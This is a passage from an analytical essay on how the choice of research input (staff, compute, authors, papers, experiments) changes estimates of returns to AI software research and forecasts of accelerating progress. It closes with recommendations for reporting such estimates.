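| Raw compute | 1.30 | 0.96 | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| Experiments that grow with the square root of final-run compute | 0.55 | 1.7 | 0.33 | 0.56 |
| Near-frontier experiments, constant number | 0 | 3.9 | 0.33 | 1.29 |

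Only the last row has an r above 1. It is an extreme case, because in it more compute doesn't help researchers unless it grows faster than their largest models. If the number of near-frontier experiments fell, r would be even higher.

The table also assumes an elasticity of substitution, σ, of exactly 1. Whitfill and Wu work out what an explosion requires in each case, with compute fixed. In the notation used here, their conditions are:

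- If σ is above 1, AI labor can increasingly replace compute, labor's weight approaches 1, and r itself has to be above 1.
- If σ is 1, r multiplied by labor's weight has to be above 1.
- If σ is below 1, the fixed compute puts a ceiling on research input. Progress then accelerates only if β is negative, meaning that gains get easier to find as software improves.

Whitfill and Wu consider the last condition fairly implausible because, if it held, human researchers alone could have set off an explosion without growing in number.

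Their own estimates of σ complicate the comparison. With raw compute they found a σ of 2.58, so the number to compare with 1 is r itself, which at 0.96 is just short instead of far below. With near-frontier experiments they found a σ of about zero, which rules out acceleration even with an r of 3.9, although the same r would favor acceleration if σ were 1. Both estimates of σ are weak, but they show that the unit and σ have to be chosen together.

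### Author and paper counts

Most published estimates of r for software use the number of authors as the input. Erdil and colleagues calculated the simple ratio of growth rates for four fields and a Bayesian estimate, which starts from a prior range of plausible values and updates it using the data.

| Field | Median r | 5th to 95th percentile | Simple ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 | 1.45 |
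| Reinforcement learning | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 | 1.66 |
| SAT solvers | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 | 4.17 |
| Linear programming | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 | 1.51 |

All four medians are above 1, but only the interval for SAT solvers excludes 1. The prior for r had a 90% range from 0.027 to 37.5, and a single average rate of progress per field was enough to narrow it this much. Erdil and colleagues warn that the results are sensitive to the prior.

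The published intervals also leave out uncertainty about who did the research, because they cover only uncertainty about the law's parameters and take the author counts as given. Dividing by 0.08, the growth rate of all AI papers, instead of 0.64, the growth rate of computer vision authors, would give computer vision an r of 11.5, which is above the published interval.

The output measure doesn't quite fit the threshold either. Acceleration depends on how many AI researchers a chip can run, so the relevant measure is how efficiently a model runs. As Epoch AI notes, the computer vision data measure training efficiency, and the reinforcement learning data measure how much experience a program needs to learn a task. A method that halves the compute needed for training may not reduce the compute needed to run the finished model. Developers can use the saved compute to train a more capable model,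 which might help as much as running more researchers, or more, but counting that gain requires estimating how many extra researchers the added capability is worth.

Ho and Whitfill applied the Bayesian method to language models, with papers as the input. Their central estimate was higher than those for computer vision or reinforcement learning, although the intervals overlap a lot. They also estimated returns using OpenAI's staff and compute as the input, which gave the 0.96 in the first table. To allow for fixed compute, they divided all their estimates by about three, which put them all below 1.

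That division suits the paper count, which represents both compute and labor, but it is less clearly suited to author counts. If authors represent labor alone, the ratio already attributes the effect of compute growth to labor, and the right correction depends on how fast compute grew in that field. For OpenAI, the staff ratio of 1.29 has to be divided by four, not three, to reach 0.32.

### Forethought's adjustments

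Forethought began with the results from Erdil and colleagues and considered the computer vision result the most relevant. It also made a rough comparison for algorithms in general. The median class of algorithms improved by 28% a year on large problems, while US programming jobs and computer science degrees grew by about 7% a year, which gives an r of around 4. Forethought advises readers to treat this figure with great caution.

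It then raised its estimate for two reasons. Better prompting, fine-tuning and tools add to the gains from more efficient training, and counting them could increase r by up to a factor of two. Software research also gives models new abilities that efficiency measures miss, and counting those could plausibly double r again. After these adjustments, its best guess was an r of about 1 to 4.

Both adjustments broaden what counts as output, but neither includes a matching change to the input. If the results of work on prompting, fine-tuning and new abilities are counted, the people who did that work should be counted too. The adjustments are fine if the number of these people grew at the same rate as the number of other researchers. But if they were a small group that grew quickly, research input grew faster than the original count, and r should rise by less than the adjustments imply.

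The last adjustment, for fixed hardware, halved the range to about 0.5 to 2, which is equivalent to giving labor a weight of a half. With Ho and Whitfill's weight of a third, the range would be roughly 0.3 to 1.3.

Forethought has several reasons for not making a larger cut. Besides cheaper experiments, it says researchers might learn from small ones. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. AI researchers could also catch bugs before an experiment starts and stop it as soon as the result is clear. But one effect favors a larger cut. Growing hardware used to give researchers new easy gains at each new scale. Fixed hardware would end those gains, and a cost share doesn't capture this effect. The halving is therefore a judgment, and a reasonable person could make the cut twice as large.

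These estimates shouldn't count as independent evidence. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, acknowledge that their model and Forethought's analysis both draw heavily on the work of Erdil and colleagues. If author counts are a poor measure of research input, all three estimates are wrong in the same direction.

### The value of 1

Cunningham and colleagues use staff and experiment compute as inputs, instead of authors or papers. They assume that both inputs and efficiency triple each year, so r = 1.10 / 1.10 = 1.

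The result is exactly at the threshold only because both rates are round numbers. If research input grew 2.5-fold a year, r would be 1.20, and if it grew 3.5-fold, r would be 0.88. Nobody knows the inputs well enough to distinguish these cases.

The input and output may also differ in scope. The tripling of efficiency comes from a study of pretraining, while the input covers a lab's whole research effort. Cunningham and colleagues also list estimates of 3.5-fold and tenfold a year for all stages of training together, which would raise r to 1.14 and 2.1.

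They don't compare r with 1, however. Their condition for self-sustaining acceleration has three parts:

r × (response of research input to AI capability) × (response of AI capability to efficiency) > 1

When capability is measured with the Epoch Capabilities Index, the last term is estimated at about 6.5, so each extra index point takes about 17% more efficiency. With r = 1, progress sustains itself if each extra point raises research input by at least 15%. The survey of Anthropic's staff implies an increase of only about 9% per point, and even that is probably too high.

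The required gain depends on r, which varies with the choice of input. It is 18% per point if the input is OpenAI compute (r = 0.85), 12% if it is staff (r = 1.29), and only 4% if it is near-frontier experiments (r = 3.9). At first sight, the observed gain of 9% is more than enough in the last case.

But the 9% describes people's own productivity, while the 3.9 applies to an index in which labor has a weight of 0.33. A 9% gain in labor raises that index by only about 3%, less than the required 4%. Cunningham and colleagues caution that research input responds less than people's own productivity does. An r from one study can be combined with a productivity gain from another only if both refer to the same input.

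### Whether data can choose the measure

The data rarely show which input fits the Jones law best, so Erdil and colleagues propose a minimum standard. With a given input, the law should fit the data significantly better than it does with λ = 0, which assumes that research has no effect.

For the US economy, they tested the research series from Bloom and colleagues against productivity from 1948 to 2014. The p-value was 0.13, so an improvement in fit this large would occur about 13% of the time even if the input had no effect. When they refitted the model to 100 resampled versions of the data, λ was negative in six, which would mean that more research slows progress.

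Because research and productivity rose almost in parallel, the 66 yearly observations provided only about as much information for estimating λ and β separately as three independent ones would.

Yet the same data give a fairly precise estimate of r if one assumes that λ is positive. The median is then 0.25 (standard error 0.056), close to the 0.32 that Bloom and colleagues found. A narrow interval for r is not evidence that the input is the right one, because the ratio of two smooth trends is easy to measure even if the trends are unrelated.

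The chess program Stockfish offers a better test because its progress was less smooth. Erdil and colleagues had 255 measurements of its efficiency and a daily count of the tests on its testing platform. With these data, they could reject λ = 0 (p = 0.004). They also fitted two versions of the law to the first 80% of the data, one with an effect of research and one without, and used each to predict the rest. The remaining data were about 16 times as likely under the version with the effect as under the version without it.

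That is decent but not decisive evidence. Volunteers might run more tests when the program is improving quickly, so progress could cause tests as well as result from them. Erdil and colleagues looked for a way to separate the two effects but didn't find a convincing one. They also chose the 80% cutoff so that the first part would include the jump from the neural network in 2020.

Stockfish also shows how badly the simple ratio can mislead. Efficiency grew by 55% a year and tests by 23%, so r = 0.55 / 0.23 = 2.4. The fitted model gives 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. The ratio requires steady growth, and the fitted exponents (λ = 0.39 and β = 0.48) imply that growth was not steady. At those average rates, the growth rate of efficiency should have been shrinking:

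λ · g_I − β · g_A = 0.39 × 0.23 − 0.48 × 0.55 = −0.17 per year

In the long run, 23% growth in tests could sustain efficiency growth of only about 0.83 × 0.23 = 19% a year. The other 36 percentage points were temporary, but the ratio attributes all of the efficiency growth to the tests. Every value in the first table is a simple ratio and could contain an error of this size in either direction.

Epoch AI gives Stockfish more weight than the four fields with author counts, because the Stockfish data are the best, and considers the result weak evidence against runaway progress. Data quality is a good reason to favor Stockfish, but its input is measured by the number of tests. Each test takes computing time as well as someone's idea for a change, so the estimate of 0.83 is closer to a return on experiments than to a return on labor. This makes it hard to say what the estimate implies for a world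 with many more AI researchers and the same number of chips.

For language models, we can't yet tell from the data which input is the right one. If efficiency and an input both grow exponentially, the Jones law fits perfectly, with r equal to the ratio of their growth rates. This is true of staff, compute, and any other quantity that grows exponentially, even one that has no effect on research. We could tell the inputs apart only if one left its exponential trend while the others stayed on theirs.

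Suppose OpenAI froze hiring for a year while its compute kept growing. If compute is the right input, efficiency would keep tripling each year. If staff is the right input, the pace would drop by the end of the freeze to about 1.8-fold a year with λ = 1, or about 2.2-fold with λ = 0.5. Published estimates of the current pace range from twofold to more than tenfold, so the effect of even a complete hiring freeze might not be clear in the data.

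### The dispute over Moore's law

Economists have argued over how much the choice of input can change a result. In *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, Guzey, Rischel and colleagues (2021) dispute the finding that Moore's law required 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in 1971. They show that four assumptions are enough to reverse it. The last column of the table adds the implied r, assuming that the number of transistors on a chip grows at a steady rate of 0.35 a year.

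| Assumption, added to those above it | Change in researchers | r |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18-fold | 5.2 |
| Exclude the companies' research outside semiconductors | 8-fold | 7.2 |
| Exclude semiconductor research for other uses, such as solar cells and sensors | 4-fold | 10.9 |
| Adjust for a fall in researchers' average ability | No change | No finite value |
| Adjust for companies that have become older and more bureaucratic | Half as many | Negative |

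Where the number of researchers does not change, they produce exponential growth at a constant rate, so β is zero and r has no finite value. In the last row, ideas are getting easier to find.

The first correction is sound, and Bloom and colleagues had already reported it as an alternative. Only about 10% of Intel's patents in the 2010s concerned semiconductors. The second correction is plausible, but Guzey and colleagues simply assume that the number of uses doubled.

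The third has the largest effect and the least support. It assumes that the typical semiconductor researcher fell from the top 0.25% of ability to the top 0.75% as the most talented people moved into software. Guzey and colleagues convert this drop into a fourfold loss of ideas by relying on studies of how many mathematically gifted children later earned patents or doctorates.

The fourth correction isn't really about the input, because a company whose bureaucracy wastes half of its researchers' time still employs and pays them. Excluding the wasted time is appropriate for estimating how hard ideas are to find under ideal conditions, but an estimate of how much progress a given research budget buys should include it.

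In a reply that Guzey and colleagues published with the essay, Bloom and colleagues argue that the finding would be wrong only if the worldwide number of researchers working on Moore's law, adjusted for ability, had been the same in 1975 and 2005. Guzey and colleagues agree that this is very unlikely and claim only that the 18-fold figure isn't robust.

The criticism and the reply can both be right. The reply makes the last two rows hard to believe, but it gives no reason to prefer 18 to 8 or 4. Across those figures, r doubles from 5.2 to 10.9, although the chips are the same. Erdil and colleagues think the criticism deserves more weight than it otherwise might, because they couldn't show that the research series for the US economy had any effect on productivity.

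Guzey and colleagues also doubt Bloom and colleagues' assumption that pay can correct for differences in ability. At Shockley Semiconductor Laboratory in 1956, the highest-paid researcher, William Shockley, earned only five times as much as the lowest-paid. In their example, an industry loses 10 geniuses and hires 1,000 ordinary researchers at a fifth of the pay. Payroll rises 20-fold, and so does research as measured by spending, even if the number of ideas hasn't changed. Pay at frontier labs is now far more unequal than it was at Shockley's, so spending there could just as well understate the growth in research.

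Another objection is that the result depends on how output is measured. Research productivity fell by a factor of 18 if each idea adds a fixed percentage to the number of transistors, but rose by a factor of 64,197 if each idea adds a fixed number of transistors. Bloom and colleagues reply that ideas have no natural unit, so they study proportional growth, which is what raises living standards. The choice is easier for AI research because the number of AI researchers that a chip can run rises in proportion to efficiency, so doublings are the right unit for asking whether progress would accelerate.

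### How to report an estimate

A study that estimates r can make its choice of input visible in three steps:

1. **State the boundary.** Name the organizations, kinds of staff and years that the input covers, and the stages of training that the efficiency measure covers. If researchers outside the boundary supplied some of the ideas, say what weight they received.
2. **Give r for at least three inputs.** For a frontier lab, these could be research staff, experiment compute and an index of the two, with the index calculated both for raw compute and for near-frontier experiments. Print the growth rates next to the results, so that readers can substitute their own. If there are yearly data, test each input against λ = 0, and if there are not, explain the choice in words.
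3. **Match the threshold.** Say which inputs AI would supply and which would stay fixed. Then multiply r by the combined weight of the inputs that AI would supply before comparing it with 1, and give the σ that this assumes. If better software also makes experiments cheaper in the forecast, count that effect in the historical input too.
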